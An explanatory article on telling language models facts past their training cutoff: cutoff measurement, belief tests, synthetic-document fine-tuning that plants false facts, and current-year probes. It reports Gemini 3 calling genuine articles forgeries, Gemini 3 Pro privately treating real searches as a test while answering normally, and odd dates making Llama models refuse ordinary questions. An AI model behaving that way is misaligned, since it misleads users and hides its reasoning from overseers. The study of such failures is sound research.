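# Telling AI models facts they do not know, and whether they come to believe them

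## How a model is told a fact, and how its belief is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions. The weights hold whatever the model can later recall without help, such as the capital of France or the plot of *Hamlet*. This is its stored knowledge, which many papers call parametric memory. The training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, but people go on using the model for months or years beyond it.

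The world changes after a model is trained, so people supply the missing facts. They type in today's date, paste a news article, attach a report or connect a search engine. A model may reason from this information. It may also dismiss a true report as fiction and give outdated advice, or accept a false one and let whoever wrote it control the answer. To detect these failures, one needs to know roughly where the model's own knowledge ends and have a way to tell whether it believes a fact or merely repeats it.

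### The knowledge cutoff

Most developers publish a cutoff for each model, although DeepSeek has stated none for its V3.2, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026). The gap between cutoff and release varies. It was eleven months for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a cutoff of May 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026, apparently also a cutoff, for all four of the company's current models.

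Giving a model a single knowledge cutoff date is a simplification. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but describes its knowledge as most reliable only through January 2025. This is probably partly because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so data collected through July includes only a fraction of what the web will eventually contain about June.

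The model cannot look up either date. Training changes the weights but does not leave a list of the documents or their dates. Unless the developer states the cutoff in the prompt or trains the model to give it, the model predicts an answer to "when does your knowledge end?" from old training text, where most discussion of cutoffs is about earlier models.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) therefore measured models' cutoffs by asking them about news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had DeepSeek-V3 draft some 8,400 questions from them, and manually selected the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the press reported the answers. One question was whom a gunman killed outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The set has about seven questions for each week of the period. They put every question to each model, with an instruction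 to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. On a sample of 500, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers ordered the scores by event date and ran PELT, an algorithm that looks for sudden shifts in the average of a series. It divides the series into stretches so that the scores in each lie close to their own average, with a penalty for every extra division. The researchers don't have to choose the number of divisions beforehand. The table shows the results for six models, some of which Pęzik and colleagues added later on their public leaderboard.

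| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | not listed | June 2024, October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | not listed | December 2024 |
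| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | not listed | August 2022, January 2025 |

Grok-4 has a clear cutoff. It averaged 1.67 out of 2 on events up to November 2024, then its score fell within weeks while its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in steps, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with this pattern was first trained on data up to early 2023, then in later rounds on a thinner selection of newer text. They may be right, but in their results at least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, show their first break in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same fortnight. Harder questions from that point on, or a change in a web source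 that all nine use, would produce the same pattern.

The last break is safer evidence, and it often falls within three months of the declared date. Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception. Its average was 1.5 for events of December 2024, 0.62 for February 2025 and 0.14 for May, although the leaderboard lists August 2025 as Anthropic's declared date. Anthropic distinguishes between reliable knowledge and training data, which probably explains much of that gap.

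Models' own answers were the worst guide to their training cutoffs. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI published for the much older GPT-3.5, so it may be repeating web text about its predecessor. Pęzik and colleagues suggest overcautious training as another possible cause.

A refusal does not prove ignorance, since developers sometimes train a model to decline questions about events that its training data did cover. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana, which has a documented cutoff of June 2025, called December 2024 the future when someone asked for that month's events. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* therefore measures models' accuracy on 2,226 dated facts separately from how often they claim to know them, and compares the two. Weaker models often make the opposite error and answer when they don't know. On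 questions about facts dated after each model's measured cutoff, gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and Google's small Gemma 3 4B only 13%, and most of the answers they gave were wrong.

A search engine helps only if the model uses it, and many questions give no sign that their answers have changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, in effect, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. It answered from outdated American standards and expressed no doubt. The European Union had set its limit at exactly that level in February 2024, some months after the last measured break in the model's knowledge.

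### Ways of telling

People can get a new fact to a model by five main routes.

| Way of telling | Who is speaking | How long it lasts | What the model can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) | The developer, or the company that runs the product | Every conversation that opens with it, until someone edits it | Only whether it fits stored knowledge and the rest of the text |
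| User's statement | A person whom the model cannot identify | The conversation | The same; it can also ask for a source |
| Attached document | The document's author, through a user who chose it and may have altered it | The conversation | Dates, names and figures inside the document, but not whether anyone really published it |
| Search result | Whoever wrote the web page, through a search engine's ranking | The conversation, though the model can repeat the search | Other pages and other outlets |
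| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) | Nobody the model can see; a developer or customer chose the texts | All conversations, until further training | Only whether it fits other stored knowledge |

The first four routes put words into the context, which is all the text that the model receives when it answers. The context is one long sequence, with markers that show where the operator's part ends and the user's begins. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message. But neither comes with proof of who wrote it, and a user can paste in text that imitates an official notice. These routes do not change the model's weights, so the information is lost when the conversation ends. Some products keep it available by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations.

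Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts. But when the model later recalls the fact, there is no document to reread and usually no trace of whether the fact came from an encyclopedia in the original training data or from a text someone wrote last week to mislead.

Experimenters therefore need to specify whether they are measuring the belief of a model or of an instance. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, define a model as a set of weights and an instance as those weights together with a particular text in the context. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then collected several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from which piece of reasoning was in the context. Two conversations with the same model and the same evidence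 can thus produce different estimates before anyone has told the model anything new, and an experimenter who asks only once may mistake this variation for the effect of a fact.

### What counts as believing

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) trained models on machine-written documents that treat a false claim as true, so they needed a working definition of belief. They count a system as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with that claim. Elsewhere they ask for such behaviour "in a wide range of contexts", and they say it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense.

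The word "consistently" matters most here. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed a narrower behavioural test, under which a model believes something if it keeps saying so when asked directly. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a version of this test, with the warning that question-answering shows only a small part of a model's behaviour and that consistency there may not carry over to other settings.

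One quick argument that models have beliefs is that they know Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects this as too simple, because a belief is defective if it is false, while a state inside a machine may represent the world without being subject to that standard. For instance, a program that predicts text has to represent what a flat-earth forum would say next, even if it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four criteria that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief, and allow that models may contain nothing that meets them. Keeling and Street, in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that the experiments meant to measure them may still not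 track the truth.

The behavioural definition lets research go ahead without an answer to any of this. A more practical objection is that a model may have no single belief for its behaviour to express. On this view, it has a collection of belief-like tendencies, and the wording of the question determines which of them appears. For example, a model that has agreed to pretend a claim is true can repeat it, explain it and reason from it at length, and would pass most behavioural tests for belief.

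Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cube when solving a physics problem, but chose the square when the researchers showed it both versions and asked which was more likely to be true. It is probably a mistake to ask which answer was its real belief, since the model had both tendencies.

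Smolin and Wilder turned the objection into something one can test. If a model holds a degree of belief, they reasoned, then a single number should be enough to predict its answers to many differently worded questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social-science experiment came out. Each case came with sixteen prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they assumed

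$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $z$ is the hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the prompt and stay the same for all cases. The requirement that $\beta_j$ be positive means that a stronger belief must always make the matching action more likely. Without some such restriction the exercise would prove little, because a single real number can in principle encode any behaviour at all.

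Smolin and Wilder inferred the single number from one group of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. In the best models, the probability a model stated when simply asked for one had over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent. Their willingness to act depended on the framing, and many needed a higher probability to place a bet at two to one than to follow the equivalent instruction to act above a probability of one third.

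The result answers the objection for one kind of belief. In all three fields, the model weighs evidence about something it does not know, and nothing in its training flatly contradicts what it reads. Haiku had trouble with gravity because a planted claim conflicted with a great deal of earlier training text, and Smolin and Wilder did not test such conflicts. It seems reasonable to speak of a strong model's belief about whether a patient is ill, but when someone tells a model a fact that contradicts its training, researchers still need to establish coherence each time.

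### Five tests

The easiest test to pass is repetition, in which an experimenter tells the model something and asks for it back, often as a multiple-choice question. A model that has the fact in its context can pass by copying, and one that does not can sometimes guess. Wang and colleagues found that models not trained on the facts scored above the 25% expected by chance with four options, because the phrasing hinted at the answer. Failing the test is informative, but passing it shows little more than that the model received the words.

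Inference questions are about something that follows from the fact, and they do not mention the fact itself. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example that a model that learns of a new planet should then think publishers are more likely to revise astronomy textbooks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, told models that cakes should be baked at 450°F, a hundred degrees too hot, and then asked them to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A sensible estimate depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Copying the fact does not help a model answer such a question, but a model that is playing along without believing the fact can still pass.

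Whether a model acts on a fact matters most when the model is an agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools. An agent may correctly say that a meeting has moved to Thursday and then book the room for Wednesday. Testing for this requires a task in which the fact changes the right action but nothing in the instructions points to the fact. Most published experiments use a substitute for such a task, such as Smolin and Wilder's decision prompts or the physics problem that Haiku solved. It is easier for a model to answer correctly when asked what it would do than to do it in the middle of other work.

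Another kind of test checks whether the model keeps the fact when challenged. Wang and colleagues showed the model the true and false accounts side by side and asked it to reason about which was more likely. Slocum and colleagues went further and had a second model argue against the planted fact. Models given the fact only in their prompt readily used it in estimates but tended to give it up under this pressure, while models taught it by fine-tuning mostly kept it. Slocum and colleagues use both kinds of test, along with an examination of the model's internal activations, to measure what they call belief depth. Scoring should count it as a failure when a model drops a true fact because a user merely asks "are you sure?", but as a success when it drops a false fact because someone shows it good counter-evidence.

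The hardest test is whether a fact changes a model's opinions on questions such as whether a policy is wise or how fast a field will advance. These questions have no answer key, and the fact is only one of several considerations. A model may accept a piece of news, draw the obvious conclusions when prompted, and still give the same general view as before. Experimenters can only compare its answers with and without the fact, over enough repetitions to distinguish a real shift from the normal variation between conversations.

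The order is rough. Haiku used the false law of gravity in its calculations but abandoned it when the researchers put both laws side by side. A model could also do the reverse, defending a claim stubbornly in argument but never using it.

### How far one report should move a belief

All five tests presuppose a view of how much the model ought to have believed. Bayes' rule supplies one. In terms of odds it reads

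$$\frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(\text{not } E \mid R)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(R \mid \text{not } E)},$$

where $E$ is the event and $R$ the report of it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often such a report would turn up if the event had happened with how often it would turn up if it had not.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a report is 20 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. If the event is a surprise, such as the sudden merger of two old rivals, a well-informed reader might have given it a 1% chance before seeing the report. The report raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, or a probability of about 17%. If the same source reports that a central bank raised its interest rate at a scheduled meeting, and the prior chance was 30%, the odds rise from 3:7 to 60:7, or a probability of about 90%.

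Although the report is equally reliable in both cases, it justifies belief only in the second. In the first, the claim is still more likely false than true. A model can therefore reasonably answer the merger story with "I can't confirm this", as long as it treats the story as a real possibility and looks further if it can. A second report with the same ratio would raise the probability of the merger to about 80%, but only if it is independent of the first. Two articles copied from one press release count as one report.

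The ratio also depends on how the news reached the model. An article the model found through its own search deserves a higher ratio than a sentence from an anonymous user, who may be joking or running a test. The prior depends on how much time has passed since the model's training cutoff. The chance that a country has a new prime minister is small a week after the cutoff and considerable three years later, so a model that assumes no time has passed will start from the wrong prior and arrive at the wrong probability even if it weighs the report perfectly.

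Models often give their lack of any record of the event as another reason for doubt. If the event would fall after the cutoff, this is not a good reason, because the model would have no memory of it whether it happened or not. The likelihood ratio of the missing memory is therefore 1, and by Bayes' rule the odds of the event do not change.

If a reported event is dated before the cutoff, the model's having no memory of it is evidence that it did not happen, and this evidence is stronger the more of the period the model learned. The 30% event can serve as an example again, assuming that the model never "remembers" things that did not occur. If the model would recall nine out of ten such events, having no memory of this one lowers its probability to about 4%, and a report with a ratio of 20 then raises it to only about 46%. If the model would recall just half of them, the missing memory lowers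 the probability to about 18%, and the same report raises it to 81%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half of the questions about 2023 and 2024, so its having no memory of an event from those years is weak evidence against the event, even though both years are before its official cutoff.

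## Telling a model what year it is

The current date is one of the simplest facts to tell a model, which needs it to judge how old its knowledge is and what to type into a search engine. In May 2025 a user of the coding tool Cursor reported, in a forum thread titled *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?*, that the tool's agent kept adding "2024" to its web searches. Telling the agent the date seemed to help. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI have released open models whose software automatically inserts a date into the system prompt.

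A capable model can usually repeat the date it has been given. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether the date also changes how a model writes about the past and the future. In most of the models they tested, the date rarely changed this.

### Two ways to find a model's year

In one method, the researchers made ten requests to each model, such as "As of today, what is the year?" They averaged the years it gave and rounded the result to a whole number to get the model's stated year.

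The other way never mentions the present. They gave the model the opening "In 1960 there" and recorded how probable it made each possible next word. "Was" and "were" fit a year in the past, and "will" fits a year to come. "Is" and "are" also count towards the future, since one can write in advance that in 2030 there is an election. The researchers repeated this for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050, and took the first year for which the present and future forms together were more probable than the past forms:

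$$y_{\text{implied}} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}.$$

A model that switches from "was" to "is" or "will" at 2023 writes as if it were 2023, so 2023 is its implied year. Van Adrichem and colleagues call the two measures the declarative and the associative current year.

Six other openings, including one about a magic show, produced the same shift from past to present. The researchers also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and the same sentence with "is". That evidence is weaker because the probability of both versions rose towards the data cutoff and fell sharply there, which could partly reflect how often each year appears in the training text, regardless of tense.

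### Where each year comes from

Developers train a model in two phases. Pre-training on web text and other documents produces a base model, which only continues text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers.

The implied year forms in pre-training. In 13 base models, it differed from the data cutoff by ten months on average. The method gives only whole years, and its estimate matched the cutoff year in four models, was off by one year in seven and was off by two years in two. An earlier method, which compares how well a model predicts dated versions of the same texts, was off by 2.7 years on average for the same models.

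The researchers could trace the origin of the implied year in OLMo 2 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. Pre-training starts with a large collection of web text and ends with a smaller, more carefully chosen one. The implied year of the version with 7 billion weights was 2022 after the first collection and 2024 after the second. The researchers also counted, without using the model, which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of each collection. These counts gave an implied year of 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second.

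The year a model states becomes consistent later, during post-training. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion weights, gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model gave 2021 for every prompt. When they instead shifted all four-digit numbers by a constant, the stated year moved with them, to within a year of the target in all eight models they made this way. One gave the year as 2223. Training to follow instructions seems to make the answer consistent, while the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

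### Trying to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move both the stated and implied years of the smaller OLMo 2 to a chosen target. They used the easiest method, writing "The current year is" and the target into the system prompt, and tested every year from 1900 to 2250. A version with ordinary fine-tuning stated the target year in only 50.7% of cases and missed by almost seven years on average. Another version, fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in every system prompt, stated the target in 94.6% of cases. However, its implied year matched the target for only six of the 351 years (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

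The second method, fine-tuning on shifted years, used the eight models described above. The third was weight editing, which makes a small, calculated change to a model's weights to replace one association with another. The researchers used a method called ROME to change what follows "The current year is", and a related method, MEMIT, to change which tense goes with which year. They trained the tense edit on other phrases, such as "During 1995 she", so that the test phrase would be new to the edited model.

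For each target, the table gives the stated year followed by the implied year. The prompt column is for the version trained with a year in its system prompt.

| Target | Year in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit of the stated year | Edit of the implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
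| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the year it targeted and barely changed the other. An edited model could therefore use the past tense for 2222 and still answer "2022" when asked what year it is.

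Fine-tuning matched the target implied year in only one of eight models. It moved the implied year forward, to 2040 and 2050, but never to before 2020. Shifting a text forward creates many sentences that describe 2030 or 2045 in the past tense. To move the implied year back to 1988, the text would have to describe 1995 as the future, and example conversations probably contain few sentences about the future to shift.

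The figure of 1.7% may understate what the prompt did to the model's grammar. It counts only the first year in which the balance tips, and a model can tip back afterwards. The researchers also scored the tenses over the whole range, with a cross-entropy that is zero if the model always uses the past before the target year and the present or future from then on:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{351}\sum_{y=1900}^{2250} \log p_y(\text{correct tense}).$$

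The version with ordinary fine-tuning, told that the year was 2223, had an implied year of 2023 and a score of 0.30. If it had switched tenses cleanly at 2023, its tense would have been wrong for all 200 years from 2023 to 2222, and the score would have been much higher. A score of 0.30 is possible only if the geometric mean of the past tense's probability over those years was at least 58%. On average, then, the model favoured the past tense for those years, as in "In 2150 there was", and 2023 was only the first year for which it favoured another tense. The published results don't include a score for the same model with no date in its prompt, so it is unclear whether the prompt caused this.

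### What happens inside the model

A model could choose a verb's tense by comparing the year in the sentence with a stored idea of the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the part of the computation that controls tense in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. They ran the model on two openings, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2030, there", copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the verb changed tense. They used a trained search to find the smallest part that would change the tense when copied.

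It was a single direction in the model's activations, located at the year's last token and present from layer 4 to layer 22. Copying a random direction instead gave the intended tense in 14% of pairs, which is the share in which both years called for the same tense anyway. The swap also worked with numbers that were not dates, succeeding more than 90% of the time in several early layers when the direction came from an arithmetic problem containing 1789.

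The model seems to recall that 1789 is in the past, much as it recalls that Paris is the capital of France, rather than compare 1789 with the current year. At first, it seems to do this whether or not the number is a year. If the model is recalling rather than comparing, this process may not use a stored current date that a system prompt could change.

The researchers found no comparable place for the stated year. They switched off parts of the network over five layers at a time and measured how the probability of a year beginning "202" changed. The parts that mattered differed between the prompts "What is the date today?" and "Current year:", and the most influential word was often the first one in the prompt. This negative result is weaker evidence than the successful swap, because switching off whole layers is crude and may miss a mechanism that several wordings share.

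### A belief or a habit of language

If a model is told it is 1988 and still continues "In 2019 there" with "was", this does not show that it secretly believes it is 2022. Nearly every document in the training data continues those words with "was", so the model can write it out of habit, as an actor in a play set in 1988 might slip into a modern phrase without doubting what year the play is set in. The fragment also gives the model no reason to apply the 1988 date, because it could come from a history book quoted in the conversation.

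Wang and colleagues' definition of belief requires consistent behaviour in a wide range of contexts, so under it the mismatch still counts against the model believing the date it was told, though it is a small piece of behaviour. A better test would make the tense matter, for instance by telling a model that it is 2028 and asking it to write to people about a conference held in 2027.

The implied year doesn't seem to agree with another indirect measure, as it should if both reflected one underlying belief about the present. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models to rate how similar pairs of years were, for all years from 1525 to 2524. People distinguish more finely between things close to them, so the researchers looked for the point where neighbouring years seemed least alike to each model. It was 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, but 2011 for Gemini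 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. Verb tense gives 2022 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, twelve years later than the estimate for the 70B model. Some of that gap could come from the difference in model size, and Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers influence their estimates.

Models can use a date they are told when a question refers to it. *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference* (Zhang and Rayz, 2025) gave four models a passage with the names removed, a "current time" such as 1905, and an event from the passage, and asked how close the event was to the current time. Ratings peaked for events at the stated time and fell for earlier and later ones, consistently for events up to about 50 years away. The models therefore used the stated date rather than the year of their training data, though they could have done this by comparing two numbers in the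 prompt, without any belief about the date.

### The year of the facts

For most users, verbs matter less than whether the model gives them this year's facts. In an appendix, van Adrichem and colleagues tried to infer which year a model treats as current from its knowledge of things that change regularly. They asked for the latest example of 18 such things, including the host city of the Summer Olympics and the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, and worded each question three ways. If a model names Pyeongchang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, that implies a year between 2018 and 2021.

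The base versions of OLMo 2 gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. The same models' verb tenses put the year at 2023 or 2024, so a model's grammar can be more up to date than the facts it gives. After fine-tuning, the models declined 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. The years that their answers implied also varied by subject, so this probe doesn't yield a single current year. Nobody told the models a date in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a date would have helped.

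Llama 2 has a lag like OLMo 2's. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,000 questions whose answers change over time and found that Llama 2, with a cutoff in 2022, mostly answered as of about 2019. Fine-tuning moved the models towards more recent answers, even when the questions didn't mention time. It could also move them towards older ones. A model fine-tuned to answer as of 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as it had before.

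Telling a model the date can help it select the right fact only if it knows when each fact was true. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,003 facts from the past, comparing the probability of the right answer after a correct date and after a wrong one. For example, "Barack Obama" should be a more probable answer to "who was the president of the USA?" after "In 2011" than after "In 1998". The five best of 18 models passed 72 to 83% of these comparisons. The most robust model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, passed every comparison for only 6% of the facts. This standard is strict because each fact came with dozens of wrong dates, but many of the errors involved facts that the models otherwise seemed to know.

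### Larger and newer models

Most of the results on changing the year come from a model with 1 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore repeated the prompting test, which needs no training, on larger and newer open models. The table shows how often each year matched the target exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
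| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The result for the small OLMo 2 holds only partly in other models. Qwen3.5 9B shows a more extreme version of the same split between the stated and implied years. In Qwen3.5 27B, however, the prompt moved the implied year exactly to the target for more than half of the targets, and in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B it moved the implied year more often than the stated one. Size alone does not explain these differences. The test also counts a prompt as a failure if it moves the implied year to within a year or two of the target but not exactly to it. It therefore seems safer to conclude that the two years can differ than that a date given in the prompt never affects a model's grammar.

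No one has published the verb-tense test for the leading commercial models, but there is evidence on whether they use up-to-date facts. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found that at least 20 of 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, knew enough about the merger to name the new province for at least half of a set of old addresses when the question mentioned the merger. When the question did not mention it, 14 of these 20 mostly answered with the old provinces, giving the new province alone in at most 11% of cases.

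Putting today's date in the system prompt helped little when the models answered without reasoning first. Ten of twelve models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of the addresses. Putting a date in the question ("as of" a given month) worked better for most models. With both a date in the question and reasoning, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

These date tests used 80 addresses and one run per model, and Phan and Nguyen designed them after seeing their first results. The questions also name wards and districts that no longer exist, which may steer a model towards text from before the reform, much as "In 2019 there" steers it towards "was". Still, the gap matters in practice, because a model can know both today's date and what changed, yet fail to connect them unless the question or its own reasoning mentions the date.

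A date in the prompt can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave six open models the same test questions, including school mathematics and programming, and changed only the date in the system prompt. When they changed one date between 2024 and 2026 to another, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, although overall accuracy moved by only about 2 percentage points. Changing the date by one day switched 4.3%. An experimenter therefore needs to compare the effect of a new date with the effect of an irrelevant change.

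Strange dates had a larger effect on two Llama models, whose system prompt gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above the current date. An automated search found dates, in years such as 1963 and 3846, that made the models often refuse ordinary questions, sometimes mentioning in their replies the gap between the cutoff and the date. Accuracy fell by up to 36.5 percentage points. An implausible year alone was not enough to cause drops this large. When the day was fixed at 14 July and the year varied from 1 to 9999, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy never fell by more than 5.2 points on the two tests where the search had lowered it most.

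## Gemini models that doubted the current date

Some models express doubt that the date in their context is the real one, rather than just ignoring it. This is called date disbelief, and the best-documented examples come from Google's Gemini models. Some told users that the year was wrong. Others gave correct, up-to-date answers, but their reasoning treated the present as fictional.

### An argument about the year

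Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had early access to Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. He told the model that it was 2025, and it refused to believe him. According to his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he kept giving it articles and images from that year, and it kept answering that they were fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" that supposedly showed genuine Wikipedia entries to be machine-written, and it found suspicious details in Google Image Search thumbnails.

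Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the news and accepted that it was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, it confirmed headlines he had already shown it, such as the delay of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and apologised for "gaslighting" him. It also wrote that its internal clock had been wrong, though a language model has no clock.

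The model received the same news both times, once from a stranger's attachments and once from a search. A search does deserve more trust, but the model needed far too much proof. Its cutoff was about ten months before the conversation, which is an ordinary gap, so it was unlikely to still be 2024. Karpathy should not have needed any articles to convince the model of that.

The system prompt may partly excuse the model's mistake. Karpathy thought he had probably received an earlier version with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt gave an old date, the model had some reason to favor it over a user's word. But an old date would not explain why the model, having reached a conclusion about the year, described signs of forgery in genuine pages to support it.

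Users had seen similar behaviour before Gemini 3. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user said they had shared a picture from a security camera and the model had replied that the year was wrong. The user played along and eventually persuaded the model that they came from the future. After that, it kept saying that it was April 2024 and that someone was somehow sending it information from 2025. Another user got the correct date from Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Gemini website but not in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, where the model insisted it was May 2024. A third pointed out that the website gives its models tools such as search.

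The security camera's owner had persuaded the model to accept facts from 2025, but the model still did not accept that the year was 2025. Gemini 3 Pro later did something similar, but its answers did not show it.

### Correct answers from a supposed 2026

In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), Jeff Kaufman describes asking Gemini 3 Pro on 12 February 2026 who led the Department of War, as the US government has called its Department of Defense since September 2025. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth. Kaufman then read Google's summary of its reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. In the trace, the model had doubted its search results because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term.

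He tried three more questions and found the same pattern in each trace.

| Question | How the reasoning explained material from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Satire or an alternate reality |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | Speculation about future models, among them GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both of which existed |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | Simulated search results, meant to test the model |
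| What have been the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | A fictional setting, a request for predictions, a wrong system clock or a test |

The prompt for the question about the vice president stated the current date, which the model took as further evidence that someone was testing it. It planned to answer as if the search results described reality, and to add a disclaimer only if necessary. Kaufman reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so a user who never opened the trace would have had no reason to suspect that the model had these doubts.

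The model reasoned about what would be true if the year were 2026, without accepting that it was. People do this too, for example when a lawyer who thinks a contract is a forgery argues about what it would require if it were genuine.

Probability makes the difference clear. Let $D$ be the claim that the situation is real and the date correct, $p$ the probability the model gives to $D$, and $E$ the search results. When someone asks who holds an office, a model that merely supposes $D$ gives the answer

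$$\arg\max_a P(a \mid D, E),$$

which is the most probable answer on the assumption that $D$ is true. The probability $p$ does not appear in this expression. The answer is therefore the same whether the model thinks $D$ is 99% likely or 1% likely, and an experimenter who asks about the facts, or about what follows from them, cannot tell acceptance from supposition.

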